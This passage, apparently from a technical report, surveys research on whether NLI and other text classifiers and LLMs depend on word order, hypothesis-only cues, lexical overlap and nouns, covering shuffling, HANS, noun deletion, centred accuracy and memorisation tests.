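Focal loss more than halved the calibration error but lowered the rate at which the model kept its labels on reordered text by only two percentage points. Temperature scaling never changes a label, so the small differences in its row must have another cause, perhaps new random shuffles.

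Gupta and colleagues also ran a better test of temperature scaling by checking whether the adjusted confidence separates sense from nonsense. They rejected every input whose adjusted confidence fell below a threshold, choosing the most useful threshold that lowered accuracy on held-out examples by no more than about three points. This rejected 58.0% of the senseless MNLI inputs and lowered accuracy to 83.4%, but it rejected only 29.2% of the senseless Quora inputs.

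Engineers fit and score all three methods on ordinary sentences, so a lower calibration error may not carry over to nonsense. In a task with two labels, confidence depends only on the gap between the two scores. Temperature scaling divides every gap by the same number, which leaves their ranking unchanged. If a senseless input had a wider gap than a sensible one before scaling, it still does afterwards, and no confidence threshold can reject the senseless input while accepting the sensible one. On the Quora questions, average confidence was 98.9% for intact pairs and 98.8% for damaged ones, which leaves little difference for a threshold to separate them by.

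### A hundred shuffles of every pair

*UnNatural Language Inference* (Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues, 2021) describes three hypothetical models of how a classifier could handle a shuffled pair that it has no way of rejecting. Model A treats shuffled sentences as meaningless and always answers "neutral". Model B fails to extract a meaning from them and gives each label the same probability. Model C is a bag-of-words model, which uses the words that occur but not their order, so it always repeats the label it gave to the intact pair.

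To see which of these real models resemble, the researchers made 100 shuffled versions of each pair. They shuffled both sentences, moved every word out of its original position, and left out pairs with a sentence too short to yield enough versions. For each pair i, they calculated aᵢ, the share of shuffles that received the correct label of the original pair. Their measure, permutation acceptance, is the share of the N pairs for which aᵢ exceeds a threshold x:

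Ωₓ = (1/N) × (number of pairs with aᵢ > x)

The large version of RoBERTa labelled 90.6% of the intact MNLI pairs correctly. For 98.7% of pairs, at least one of the 100 shuffles received the correct label. This second figure is a generous maximum, because each pair gets 100 tries, needs only one success, and the success can be identified only by someone who knows the correct label. It therefore doesn't show that shuffling improved the model. If Model B picked labels at random, its probability of missing on all 100 tries would be (2/3)¹⁰⁰, or about 2 in a billion billion, so it would score practically 100%. Model A would score about 33%, and Model C would score 90.6%, the same as on intact pairs. The 98.7% result rules out Model A but is not evidence of a real ability over random guessing.

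Other figures from the same experiment are more informative. For 79.4% of the pairs, more than a third of the shuffles received the correct label. Random guessing would achieve this for somewhat under half of the pairs. When RoBERTa was right about the intact pair, it was also right on an average of 70.7% of the shuffles, whereas Model C would have been right on all of them. When RoBERTa was wrong about the intact pair but right on at least one shuffle, the average was 38.3%. This is not far above chance, so most of these apparent corrections would be expected from a hundred tries anyway. For just over a tenth of the pairs, every shuffle received the correct label. RoBERTa thus comes closest to Model C, but word order does affect its answers. A version trained and tested on Chinese behaved similarly.

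RoBERTa and similar models were right more often when a shuffle happened to keep more of the original neighbouring words together, and when a word's new neighbours were of the grammatical types that usually surround it. Sinha and colleagues suggest that the models partly reconstruct the sentence from what they have learned about which words usually appear near each other. Even so, these models correctly labelled 66% of the shuffled sentences that kept the fewest original neighbours together.

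The researchers also measured entropy, or how evenly a model spreads probability across the labels. It was low on MNLI and SNLI, so the models favored one label, unlike Model B. But the researchers measured only shuffles that had received the correct label, where a model is likely to be more confident. The average confidence of about 95% that Gupta's team found is stronger evidence because it includes cases where the model didn't give the correct label.

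Two experts in NLI labelled 200 of the shuffled pairs and got 58.1% and 37.8% right. Sinha and colleagues contrast these scores with RoBERTa's, which was 100% by design because they had picked only shuffles it labelled correctly. A fairer comparison uses the half of the sample where RoBERTa had also been right about the intact pair. On that half, the better expert scored 64.9%, not far below RoBERTa's average of 70.7% over all shuffles of such pairs, and the other expert scored 41.1%.

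### What the classifiers rely on

In *Out of Order*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2020) extended the test to six two-label GLUE tasks, three of which are new to this report. In CoLA, the model judges whether a sentence is grammatically acceptable. RTE is a small NLI dataset with the labels "entailment" and "not entailment". In QNLI, the model decides whether a passage contains the answer to a question.

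The team used only examples that a classifier had labelled correctly, with equal numbers for each label, and shuffled one sentence in each. Accuracy was therefore 100% before shuffling, and would fall to 50% if the classifier rejected all shuffled text or guessed. In a second test, they only swapped two randomly chosen nouns. The results are averages over classifiers built on BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, a smaller version of BERT.

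| Task | Still correct, words shuffled (%) | Still correct, two nouns swapped (%) | Confidence, intact | Confidence, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 50.69 | 71.75 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| RTE | 75.69 | 85.86 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| QQP | 83.19 | 86.90 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| MRPC | 83.89 | 96.51 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| SST-2 | 84.04 | 97.78 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| QNLI | 89.42 | 94.31 | 0.98 | 0.96 |

On every task except CoLA, the classifiers kept between 75% and 90% of their correct answers, and confidence fell by about two points. The figure for CoLA was near chance, as it should be, because the classifiers called almost all the shuffled sentences unacceptable, which matches the original label in half of the cases. They were right to be confident in those answers. So the same pretrained models do react to word order when the task is to judge grammar.

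The other percentages slightly overstate the fault. On QQP, "not duplicate" is a reasonable label for a pair with a shuffled question, and it was already the correct label for half of the examples. But even if the classifiers kept that label for all of that half, they still had to label at least 66% of the true duplicates "duplicate" after the shuffle to reach 83.19% overall.

Swapping two nouns keeps a sentence grammatical but often changes its meaning. In one QNLI passage, Phillips managed Apollo from January 1964 until the first manned landing in July 1969. A RoBERTa classifier correctly labeled the passage as answering how long Phillips managed the Apollo missions. After a swap changed the question to "How long did Apollo manage the Phillips missions?", the classifier gave the same label with 0.99 confidence. Keeping a label after a swap isn't always an error, however. Exchanging two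 nouns in a film review seldom turns praise into criticism, so keeping 97.78% of the labels on SST-2 may be entirely correct.

Pham and colleagues used LIME to find out which words the classifiers relied on. LIME hides many random selections of words and estimates how much each word adds to the model's confidence. On CoLA and RTE, the average importance of a word fell by 0.036 and 0.019 after shuffling. On the other four tasks it changed by only about 0.008, so each word contributed nearly the same amount regardless of the words around it. The team had chosen examples whose labels stayed the same across five different shuffles, which favours this result, so it is weaker evidence about examples where a shuffle changed the label.

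For film reviews, the important words were often the ones a reader would expect. In "the film 's performances are thrilling", the word "thrilling" suggests a positive review whatever the word order. The researchers looked up the most important word of each review in a dictionary of positive and negative words, which contained 57% of them. The review was positive in all 174 cases where that word was positive, and negative in 119 of the 126 cases where it was negative.

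Tasks that compare two texts need another explanation, and Pham and colleagues looked for it in the attention heads. For each word, an attention head assigns weights to the other words and passes on information from them in proportion to those weights. RoBERTa's base version has 144 heads. In each QNLI example they examined, the team looked for the head whose three strongest links between question and passage joined the words most similar in spelling, such as "manage" and "managed". They repeatedly found the same 15 heads, which made these links whether or not the question was shuffled.

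Switching off those 15 word-matching heads lowered accuracy on the selected QNLI examples from 100% to 75.54%, while switching off 15 random heads lowered it only to 96.96%. With the word-matching heads off, accuracy was about 91% on examples where the passage contained the answer. It was 77.91% on an evenly mixed set, which implies about 65% on examples where the passage did not contain the answer. If the heads merely found matching words and counted them as evidence for an answer, switching them off should have lowered accuracy more when the passage contained the answer, but it lowered it less.

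### Learning from shuffled text

If word order matters so little to these classifiers, they should be able to learn the tasks without it. Gupta and colleagues trained RoBERTa on shuffled MNLI hypotheses only and tested it on intact ones. It scored 84.6%, compared with 87.3% after normal training. In a similar experiment with RoBERTa-large, Sinha and colleagues shuffled both sentences of every training pair and got 87.7%, compared with 90.6%.

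Gupta's team concludes that the models use the wrong kind of evidence, or at least not the kind a person would use. The scores could also just mean that MNLI seldom requires word order, since an ideal reader who learned the task from jumbled sentences might also lose only a few points. Neither experiment removed order altogether, because both started from a RoBERTa model already trained on a huge amount of ordinary text.

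In *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021) pretrained new RoBERTa models on books and Wikipedia with the words in each sentence shuffled, then fine-tuned them on normal examples. Across the tasks scored by accuracy, these models were on average only 3.3 points worse than one pretrained on normal text. On MNLI they scored 82.64%, compared with 86.08% for the normal model. Even on PAWS, a paraphrase dataset full of pairs that share most of their words but may differ in meaning, they scored 89.69%, compared with 94.49%.

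The result seems to strengthen the case that these models are little more than bags of words, and the researchers argue that statistics about which words occur together explain most of the success of pretraining. But position embeddings evidently help even when the training text is scrambled. These are lists of numbers that mark a word as first, second, third and so on, and RoBERTa knows the order of its input only through them. When the researchers removed them, accuracy dropped to 57.22% on PAWS and 63.35% on MNLI, although the model had read normal text.

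Part of the explanation is that the models learn word order during fine-tuning. When Sinha and colleagues shuffled the fine-tuning examples as well, scores barely fell on QQP and QNLI but fell noticeably on the other datasets, especially CoLA, RTE and PAWS. Shuffled pretraining also did damage that the GLUE scores don't show. In one test, the model had to choose between the singular and plural form of a verb, with a distracting noun between the verb and its subject. The model pretrained on normal text was right 91.17% of the time and the one pretrained on shuffled text 58.96%, where guessing would give 50%.

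Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues (2022), in *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)*, found a second explanation, which is that the shuffled text kept some of its original order. The earlier team had shuffled whole words before RoBERTa split the rarer ones into pieces. The pieces of each word therefore stayed together in the right sequence, so the model could still learn that neighbouring positions belong together. Some words in short sentences also kept their original neighbours by chance, because short sentences allow few arrangements.

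Ravishankar's team tested for the remaining information with a probe, a small classifier trained on a model's internal activations to see what they contain. The probe received the activations for two words of an intact sentence and predicted which word came first. It was right 80.4% of the time for the normal model, 71.8% for the model pretrained on shuffled text and 50.2% for the model without position embeddings. Such a probe can show that information is present, but not that the model uses it for a task.

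They therefore also fine-tuned the models on harder tasks. On COPA, where the model picks the more plausible cause or effect of an event, shuffled pretraining lowered accuracy by only 1.9 points. Fine-tuning did not make up for shuffled pretraining on WinoGrande, where the model must work out which of two candidates a sentence refers to. Accuracy fell from 62.9% to 55.7%, more than half of the way down to chance. The researchers illustrate the difficulty with "Sid explained his theory to Mark but he couldn't convince him". Both names go equally well with the other words, so only the order shows who was explaining and therefore who failed to convince.

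### When only the order gives the answer

In most sentences, the words alone suggest who did what. Anyone given "chopped", "chef" and "onion" in any order will assume that the chef did the chopping. A model that keeps its interpretation when these words are shuffled may be ignoring order, or it may be guessing sensibly, as a person would. Papadimitriou, Futrell and Mahowald (2022), in *When classifying grammatical role, BERT doesn't care about word order*, distinguished these possibilities with sentences like "The onion chopped the chef", where the word order contradicts the meaning that the words suggest.

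BERT processes text in a series of layers, and they trained a probe on each layer's activations to tell whether a noun was the subject or the object of its verb. For ordinary sentences, the probes were accurate from the first layer on, because the noun alone is enough to indicate its role. For nouns in unexpected roles, the early layers reflected the word's usual role, and the probes became accurate only in the later ones. When the researchers swapped subject and object, keeping the words the same, the later layers clearly distinguished "onion" as the subject of "chop" from "onion" as its object.

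A cruder cue, such as "the subject comes early", does not explain this. After the team scrambled sentences so that no word moved more than two places, subjects still tended to come early. The probes stayed accurate on nouns in their usual roles, but did little better than chance on nouns in unexpected roles. An average over all sentences would have hidden this difference, since most nouns are in their usual roles. Average scores on MNLI or QQP have the same problem.

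Chen, O'Donnell and Reddy (2024), in *When does word order matter and when doesn't it?*, measured this redundancy using mutual information, or how much a scrambled sentence reveals about the original. If it reveals a lot, the original order added little information. Models gave the same answer to both versions more often when the order was redundant. The strength of the effect depended on the task. On SST-2 the answers hardly ever changed, but on RTE, agreement fell to near chance for sentences whose order was informative.

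In a more recent study, *A Typologically Grounded Evaluation Framework for Word Order and Morphology Sensitivity*, Feldman, Barak and Peng (2026) hid one word per sentence and had two multilingual relatives of BERT and RoBERTa fill it in, without fine-tuning. When they shuffled the rest of the sentence, accuracy fell to nearly zero in English, German, Spanish, Russian and Chinese, and the right word was seldom even among the five best guesses. A steeper fall is to be expected here, because naming an exact word is much harder than choosing among three labels. Still, accuracy would not have fallen at all if the pretrained models ignored word order.

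Together these replies show that BERT and its relatives can use word order. A classifier fine-tuned on MNLI largely does without it because using it rarely helps on the training examples. The redundancy of word order justifies the label the model gives a shuffled pair, but not its confidence. Even if the original label always counts as correct after a shuffle, which is the most lenient test, the figures from *UnNatural Language Inference* show RoBERTa getting only about two thirds of the shuffled MNLI pairs right. Gupta's team, using a smaller RoBERTa and shuffling only the hypothesis, found an average confidence of about 95%. The two experiments differ too much to calculate the exact gap between confidence and accuracy, but that confidence is far too high for a model that is right two thirds of the time.

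### Teaching a classifier to reject word salad

Entropy regularisation, which Feng's team used on shortened questions, also lowers confidence on shuffled ones. Gupta and colleagues got better results with a simpler remedy, an extra label called "invalid". They made all nine kinds of damaged version from each of half the training examples and trained the classifier to label them "invalid". It then recognised 97.1% of the damaged MNLI inputs, while accuracy on intact pairs fell from 87.3% to 85.4%. On SNLI it recognised 98.4% with no loss of accuracy.

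In *Towards preserving word order importance through Forced Invalidation*, Al-Negheimish, Madhyastha and Russo (2023) refined the method by shuffling chunks of one, two or three words, so that some of the "invalid" examples keep short stretches of natural text. A BERT classifier trained this way on MNLI flagged 94% to 100% of shuffled inputs as invalid, depending on the chunk size and which sentence of the pair they shuffled. It wrongly flagged about 1.4% of intact pairs. It worked just as well on ANLI, which it had not seen in training.

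The training also made the classifier less prone to a well-known error on intact sentences, accepting a hypothesis that copies a stretch of the premise but doesn't follow from it. For example, "the judge near the lawyer slept" doesn't entail "the lawyer slept". The ordinary BERT classifier correctly rejected 0.58% of such hypotheses, and the one trained to detect shuffled text rejected 38.14%.

The remedy worked less well on SWAG, a multiple-choice test in which the model picks the most likely continuation of a scene. Shuffling the opening sentence hardly affected the retrained model's choices. Al-Negheimish and colleagues traced this to the dataset. A model can answer 60% of the items without seeing the opening sentence, so it has little need to detect the shuffling.

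A classifier with an "invalid" label also has to be trained on the right kind of nonsense. Gupta and colleagues trained separate versions, each on one transformation, and tested them on the others. The version trained on Shuffle caught 99.6% of sorted sentences but only 52.3% of PBSMT's output and 32.9% of the sentences with half their words dropped. The version trained on CopySort caught nearly all CopySort inputs but only 0.7% of the sentences with dropped words and 0.05% of PBSMT's output. It had learned to recognise a copy of the premise with its words in alphabetical order, which is much easier than telling whether a sentence makes sense.

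## Sentences without nouns and pairs without premises

A classifier can often label a shuffled pair correctly because the words alone indicate the right label. In NLI datasets, the words of the hypothesis may be enough, even though the task is to compare it with a premise. Researchers showed this in 2018 with classifiers that never saw the premise. Others later deleted every noun from both sentences and tested fine-tuned classifiers, then LLMs in November 2026. Accuracy stayed surprisingly high on some datasets.

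### Guessing the label from the hypothesis

In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple text classifier on hypotheses alone. It labelled 67.0% of SNLI pairs and about 53% of MNLI pairs correctly. Always choosing the most common label would get about 35% right.

The cues come from how people wrote the hypotheses. Workers on SNLI saw a sample premise about two dogs running through a field. The sample entailment was "There are animals outdoors", the neutral sentence added that some puppies were running "to catch a stick", and the contradiction put the pets on a couch. Many workers seem to have copied these tricks. To find the resulting patterns, Gururangan and colleagues calculated the pointwise mutual information of each word and label:

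PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / (p(word) × p(label)) ]

Suppose a word occurs in 1% of hypotheses and a third of all hypotheses are contradictions. If the word and label were unrelated, 0.33% of hypotheses would be contradictions containing the word. If the actual figure is 0.9%, it is 2.7 times the expected figure, and the PMI is about 1.

General words such as "animal" and "outdoors" scored highest for entailment, and "tall", "sad" and "because" scored high for neutral. The words that scored high for contradiction were "nobody", "no", "never", "nothing" and "sleeping", which conflicts with almost any activity in a photograph. Length also helped predict the label, since about half of the SNLI hypotheses with five words or fewer were entailments and half of those with at least twelve were neutral.

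These cues can also produce high confidence. In *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026), a hypothesis-only model relied on words like "not" and "nobody" to predict contradiction. Its average confidence was 0.84 for contradiction, 0.62 for neutral and 0.58 for entailment.

In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) ran the same kind of test on ten datasets. Their hypothesis-only model beat always guessing the most common label on six, and on one it scored 86.6%, above the best published result for models that saw both sentences (80.6%). The gains were largest on SNLI and MNLI, where people had written the hypotheses on request. Poliak and colleagues add that such a model may sometimes use knowledge of the world, which is easier to defend than using a writer's habits. For example,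 one school science dataset includes the hypothesis "Humans typically have 23 pairs of chromosomes", which a well-informed reader would accept without any premise.

Gururangan's team tested whether ordinary models depend on the cues by dividing each test set into "easy" pairs, which the hypothesis-only classifier got right, and "hard" pairs, which it got wrong. The best of three models that read both sentences scored 87.6% on easy MNLI pairs and 64.1% on hard ones. The team concludes that such models rely heavily on the cues. But easy pairs may also be easier for legitimate reasons, since "animal" does follow from "dog". A model that used only the cues this classifier had learned would get every hard pair wrong, so the 64.1% must reflect other evidence, probably including the premise.

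Pairs written by LLMs have the same problem. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024), hypothesis-only classifiers did well on LLM-written pairs, as they do on human-written ones. Classifiers trained on one LLM's sentences did much better on other LLMs' sentences than on SNLI, which suggests that LLMs share writing habits.

### Hypotheses that reuse the premise's words

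Other shortcuts involve both sentences. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that classifiers predict "entailment" whenever the hypothesis repeats words from the premise. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, they built a test called HANS around three versions of this rule.

| Rule: predict "entailment" if the hypothesis is… | Premise | Hypothesis that doesn't follow |
|---|---|---|
| made up of words from the premise (lexical overlap) | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. |
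| an unbroken stretch of the premise (subsequence) | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. |
| a complete grammatical unit of the premise (constituent) | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. |

HANS has 30,000 pairs generated from templates, and the rule gives the right answer for half of them. McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned BERT and three older models on MNLI, then counted "neutral" and "contradiction" together as "non-entailment", so that guessing would score 50%. All four models were almost always right where the rule worked and scored far below 50% where it failed. BERT scored 0% when the subject and object were swapped, as in "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge". Even on these pairs, the models almost always gave more than half of their probability to one label.

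MNLI provides little training signal against the overlap rule. Its training set contains 2,158 pairs that support the rule and 261 that contradict it. In 133 of those 261, the premise has a negation that the hypothesis lacks, so a model can label them correctly by using negation as a second shortcut. McCoy and colleagues attribute the errors mainly to the training data, since other research had found that BERT can distinguish the subject of a sentence from the object. Adding HANS-like examples to the training data reduced the errors.

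The copied-phrase error that training on shuffled text partly corrected is of the subsequence type, and it persists in models fine-tuned on MNLI. In *UNMASK* (2026), an ordinary BERT classifier correctly rejected 9.5% of the misleading lexical-overlap hypotheses, 1.4% of the subsequence ones and 5.3% of the constituent ones. The best method for training against shortcuts raised these figures to 55.5%, 19.3% and 34.7%, though the first varied widely between training runs. LLMs can learn the same error. In *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026), a LLaMA and a Qwen model fine-tuned on a small part of MNLI rejected only 39.2% and 45.1% of the hypotheses they should have rejected.

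Without such fine-tuning, GPT-4 did much better. In *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (2024), it scored between 73.5% and 100% on test sets built around the three overlap rules, compared with 85.6% on ordinary MNLI pairs.

### Changing the premise

A classifier that can predict the label from the hypothesis alone may still use the premise when it is given. *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (Srikanth and Rudinger, 2022) compares such a classifier to a person who learns a task from examples that make cheating possible. The person has to cheat if half of each example is missing, but may learn to do the task properly if the examples are complete.

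They tested this by editing the premises of SNLI pairs. They chose pairs that a hypothesis-only or bag-of-words model had labelled correctly, since these were the most likely to contain cues. One researcher rewrote each premise so that a different label became correct, and the other checked the new pair without seeing the intended label. In one pair, the hypothesis was that a little girl is riding her ox in a desert. The original premise had her walking the ox through a green field, which contradicts the hypothesis. In the new premise, she rides the ox through the Sahara, which entails it.

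An ordinary RoBERTa classifier trained on SNLI labelled about 73% of the 300 edited pairs correctly, compared with 16% for a bag-of-words model. RoBERTa's weakest result was 42%, on neutral pairs that had become entailments. Srikanth and Rudinger also edited 300 items from a related task, in which the model judges whether a new fact makes a hypothesis more or less likely. RoBERTa's confidence in the old label usually fell after the edit. In a small cluster of cases it stayed high although the label was now wrong, which they attribute to strong cues in the part they had left unchanged.

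This is good evidence against the claim that models trained on SNLI ignore the premise, but it is compatible with the failures on HANS. The edits introduced new words, such as "Sahara", whereas HANS pairs contain the same words and differ only in how the sentence connects them. A model could notice a new word but miss a change in sentence structure.

*Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) applies the same distinction to LLMs that judge where an AI agent's work went wrong. Its test moves a cue but leaves the agent's error in place, so any change in the judge's answer must come from the cue.

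### Deleting every noun

In *NLI Data Sanity Check*, Talman, Apidianaki and colleagues (2021) removed whole classes of words from MNLI. A program tagged each word by part of speech, then deleted all the words of one class from the premise and the hypothesis. Without its nouns, a hypothesis about three plants became "The third was a different from the first two".

A BERT classifier trained on normal MNLI text scored 83.7% on intact pairs and 69.8% on pairs without nouns. When the researchers removed nouns from the training data and tested on intact pairs, it scored 80.7%. Keeping only nouns and verbs in the test pairs lowered accuracy more, to 52.9%. On the first round of ANLI, a dataset whose writers had to fool a model, deleting nouns lowered a RoBERTa classifier's accuracy from 73.8% to 43.7%. Talman and colleagues conclude that MNLI contains many cues that survive the deletion and that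 ANLI contains fewer.

A year later, the team extended the experiment to eight GLUE tasks in *How Does Data Corruption Affect Natural Language Understanding Models?* (Talman, Apidianaki and colleagues, 2022). RoBERTa's accuracy on film reviews fell only from 94.6% to 87.3% without nouns. This may be reasonable, since a review that called a film an "unclassifiably awful study" still contains "awful" without the noun. On the grammar task CoLA, RoBERTa's score, a correlation multiplied by 100, fell from 64.1 to 17.8.

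RoBERTa might also stay accurate after the nouns are deleted by guessing them, since it was pretrained to fill gaps in text. In news sentences from the paraphrase task, it correctly guessed a hidden noun 34.1% of the time when the other nouns were present and 14.7% of the time when they were missing too. Guessing could therefore explain some of the remaining accuracy, but the model could not recover most of the exact words.

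### The 2026 comparison with LLMs

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis repeated these experiments with their eight LLMs, using nineteen alterations. Some removed one class of words, some kept only certain classes, some shuffled words or short phrases, and one removed the premise. They used smaller selections for four models that they reached through a commercial service.

Damaged input pushed some LLMs towards a single answer. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave its most frequent answer to 52% of intact MNLI pairs and to 87% of pairs without nouns. Raw accuracy then falls both because the model has lost information and because it has a new general preference for one label, which can outweigh the information that is left. These two effects are hard to separate.

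Centred accuracy removes the general preference for particular labels. For each alteration, the researchers averaged each label's score over all the items, subtracted these averages from every item's scores, and took the label with the highest result as the answer. This adjustment doesn't use the correct labels. In an invented example, the average log-probabilities on noun-less pairs are −1.8 for entailment, −0.3 for neutral and −2.8 for contradiction. One pair scores −1.0, −0.6 and −2.6, so the raw answer is "neutral". After subtraction, its scores are +0.8, −0.3 and +0.2. The answer becomes "entailment" because this pair looks more like an entailment than the average noun-less pair.

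To compare systems that start from different accuracies, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis calculated how much of its above-chance performance each one retains:

R = 100 × (s_pert − c) / (s_clean − c)

Here s_clean is the score on intact items, s_pert is the score on altered items, and c is the score expected from guessing. R is 100 if the alteration does no harm and 0 if performance drops to chance. Qwen3.8-27B scored 88.9% on intact MNLI pairs, and its R without nouns was 63. Guessing among three labels gives 33.3%, so the model scored 55.6 points above chance on intact pairs. Without nouns it kept 63% of that margin, or about 35 points, for an accuracy of about 68%.

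| System | MNLI, intact (%) | R without nouns | ANLI, intact (%) | R without nouns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 87.8 | 72 | 56.1 | 24 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 89.3 | 70 | 61.6 | 19 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 88.8 | 68 | 51.4 | 14 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 88.9 | 63 | 75.2 | 29 |
| GPT-4o | 81.5 | 56 | 71.4 | 26 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 74.2 | 49 | 57.7 | 25 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 67.2 | 47 | 55.6 | 25 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 80.7 | 36 | 63.6 | 23 |
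| Grok 4.7, reasoning | 71.8 | 43 | 77.9 | 38 |

The accuracies on intact pairs are uncentred. R is calculated from centred accuracy for every model except RoBERTa, Mistral Large 3 and Grok 4.7. Centring matters most for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whose R on MNLI would be 22 without it.

The systems that answered directly kept 36% to 72% of their above-chance performance on MNLI but only 14% to 29% on ANLI. Model size made little difference. The two OLMo models, trained on the same data, had nearly the same R on MNLI. Shuffling all the words produced a similar contrast. The six LLMs with centred scores kept 32% to 52% on MNLI and 2% to 26% on ANLI.

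Grok 4.7, which reasons before it answers, kept almost as much on ANLI (38%) as on MNLI (43%). This could be a sign that reasoning models behave differently, but the experiment can't establish that. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis urge caution because the result comes from one model, tested on the first 400 items of each task and scored by raw accuracy.

The contrast between the datasets might arise because ANLI depends more on specific details, rather than because of shortcuts. Deleting numbers, for instance, left the four openly released LLMs with 96% to 98% of their above-chance performance on MNLI but 65% to 71% on ANLI. If ANLI hypotheses depend on names and figures more often, deleting nouns would reduce performance more on ANLI even if neither dataset had any cues. Ruling this out requires items that share their premises but differ in their cues.

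The study also measured accuracy, not confidence. It shows how much evidence for the original label remains in a model's scores, but a model could retain that evidence and still be less confident in its answer.

### Memorised pairs or surviving cues

MNLI may have been in the LLMs' pretraining data, because it has been on the internet for years. A model that had memorised a pair might recognise it even with the nouns removed. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis looked for signs of memorisation in three ways.

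They first hid a word in each item and had Qwen3.8-27B predict it. The model was right 43% to 70% of the time on the sentence-pair tasks, but mostly because the word also appeared in the other sentence. When they hid only words that occurred nowhere else in the item, it was right 23% to 35% of the time, and did about as well on ANLI as on MNLI. They then measured the probability a model assigns to the least likely words of an item, which should be relatively high if the model has memorised the text. OLMo 3 32B gave these words the highest probabilities in the first two rounds of ANLI, perhaps because the premises in those rounds come from Wikipedia.

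For the third test, they searched OLMo's public pretraining data for 13-word sequences from the items and found 72% of the premises from the first round of ANLI but only 21% of MNLI's. Long hypotheses from either dataset were rare. If exposure helped, the alterations should have hurt performance less on items whose premises were in the data. Seven of 80 comparisons showed a difference larger than the margin of error, compared with about four expected by chance, and the differences went in both directions.

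These tests have gaps. The search covered the training data of an earlier OLMo version and would miss paraphrased copies, and the other models' training data are secret. Still, the tests don't support memorisation as an explanation. Memorisation also wouldn't easily explain why RoBERTa shows the same contrast, since it was fine-tuned on MNLI's training pairs and tested on different ones.

If the shortcut explanation is right, pairs that a hypothesis-only classifier gets right should lose fewer points than other pairs when nouns are removed, but not when the words that carry the cue are removed. For OLMo 3 32B, these easy pairs lost 7.5 points less than the hard ones when nouns were removed, and 18.1 points less when the premise was removed. When only nouns and verbs remained, which removes "not", "no" and "never", easy pairs instead lost 2.3 to 4.4 points more than hard ones in both OLMo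 models and Qwen3.8-27B.

The hosted models showed no such pattern on MNLI. GPT-4o even lost 9.2 points more on the easy pairs when nouns were removed. The paper leaves the reason open. These models might have memorised MNLI, or they might use cues such as word overlap, which a simple classifier that sees only the hypotheses can't detect.

The most direct test used 368 new items that no model could have seen. Most of the premises came from Wikipedia pages written after 1 September 2026. Two LLMs that were not being tested wrote hypotheses for these premises in two styles. They followed MNLI's instructions and examples for the MNLI style, and had to avoid the best-known cues, such as negation in contradictions, for the cue-free style. Fourteen volunteers labelled the items, and the researchers kept only those on which the volunteers agreed with the intended label. This left 168 items in MNLI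 style, 148 cue-free items and 52 pairs taken from revisions of Wikipedia articles.

| | MNLI style | Cue-free |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on intact items, eight LLMs (%) | 98–100 | 93–98 |
| R without nouns, eight LLMs | 50–75 | 37–57 |
| R with only nouns and verbs, seven LLMs | 42–59 | 62–74 |

Without nouns, every LLM, including the hosted ones and Grok 4.7, kept more of its performance on the MNLI-style items than on the ANLI-style items. With only nouns and verbs left, all seven models tested kept more on the ANLI-style items. Memorisation cannot explain either result. A greater dependence on nouns in ANLI's subject matter cannot explain them either, because both styles use the same premises here.

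The comparison still has weaknesses. Most items had a single annotator, and none of the volunteers was a native English speaker. The cue-free hypotheses are also longer, so they may keep more usable content when only nouns and verbs remain, which could explain part of the reversal. The new MNLI-style items also exaggerate the cues they imitate, since a hypothesis-only classifier trained on MNLI scored 65.5% on them and 54.3% on MNLI itself.

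These LLMs were 93% to 98% accurate on intact cue-free items, so they can label pairs correctly without the familiar cues. Their success on damaged MNLI pairs therefore doesn't prove that they use shortcuts on intact ones.

### Questions that need no evidence

A model can also keep its answer because it already knew the answer. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested this with 1,519 yes-or-no questions from BioASQ, a biomedical dataset that includes passages from research papers as evidence. They damaged or removed the passages and left the questions intact. A classifier that saw only the questions did no better than always giving the more common answer, so the wording of the questions provided no obvious shortcut.

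As the evidence got worse, most models answered "yes" more often. The researchers therefore scored them by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen question whose answer is "yes" gets a higher "yes" score than one whose answer is "no". Without evidence, five LLMs kept 64% to 89% of their above-chance AUC, compared with 26% to 51% on MNLI without the premise. Reducing the passages to nouns and verbs hardly hurt performance. The most likely reason is that the models had learned the biomedical facts in pretraining, which makes the answer legitimate even though it doesn't come from the passage.

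Reasoning models can also score well above chance on multiple-choice tests when they see only the options, and earlier LLMs could too. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, gave four openly released LLMs only the options from three tests, along with a few solved examples. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and test, the LLMs did significantly better than always choosing the letter that was most often correct, by up to 33 percentage points. The highest score, 58.5%, came from HellaSwag, where people wrote the right answers and a program wrote the wrong ones, so differences in style may have given the answers away.

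To test for memorisation, the researchers showed the question with the correct answer in all four positions, so that only a model that remembered the correct letter could pick it out. They also tried leaving the options blank and removing them entirely. Across these tests, the models beat the baseline only once, by a small margin.

They then had the models judge each option separately as true or false. On the science test ARC and the general-knowledge test MMLU, this worked less well than showing all the options together, so the models were probably comparing the options. They also asked each model to guess the missing question and then answer it, which gave results close to those from the options alone. Among the ARC questions LLaMA-2 guessed that one of the options could answer, 42% matched the meaning of the original when the model's answer was right, and none did when it was wrong.

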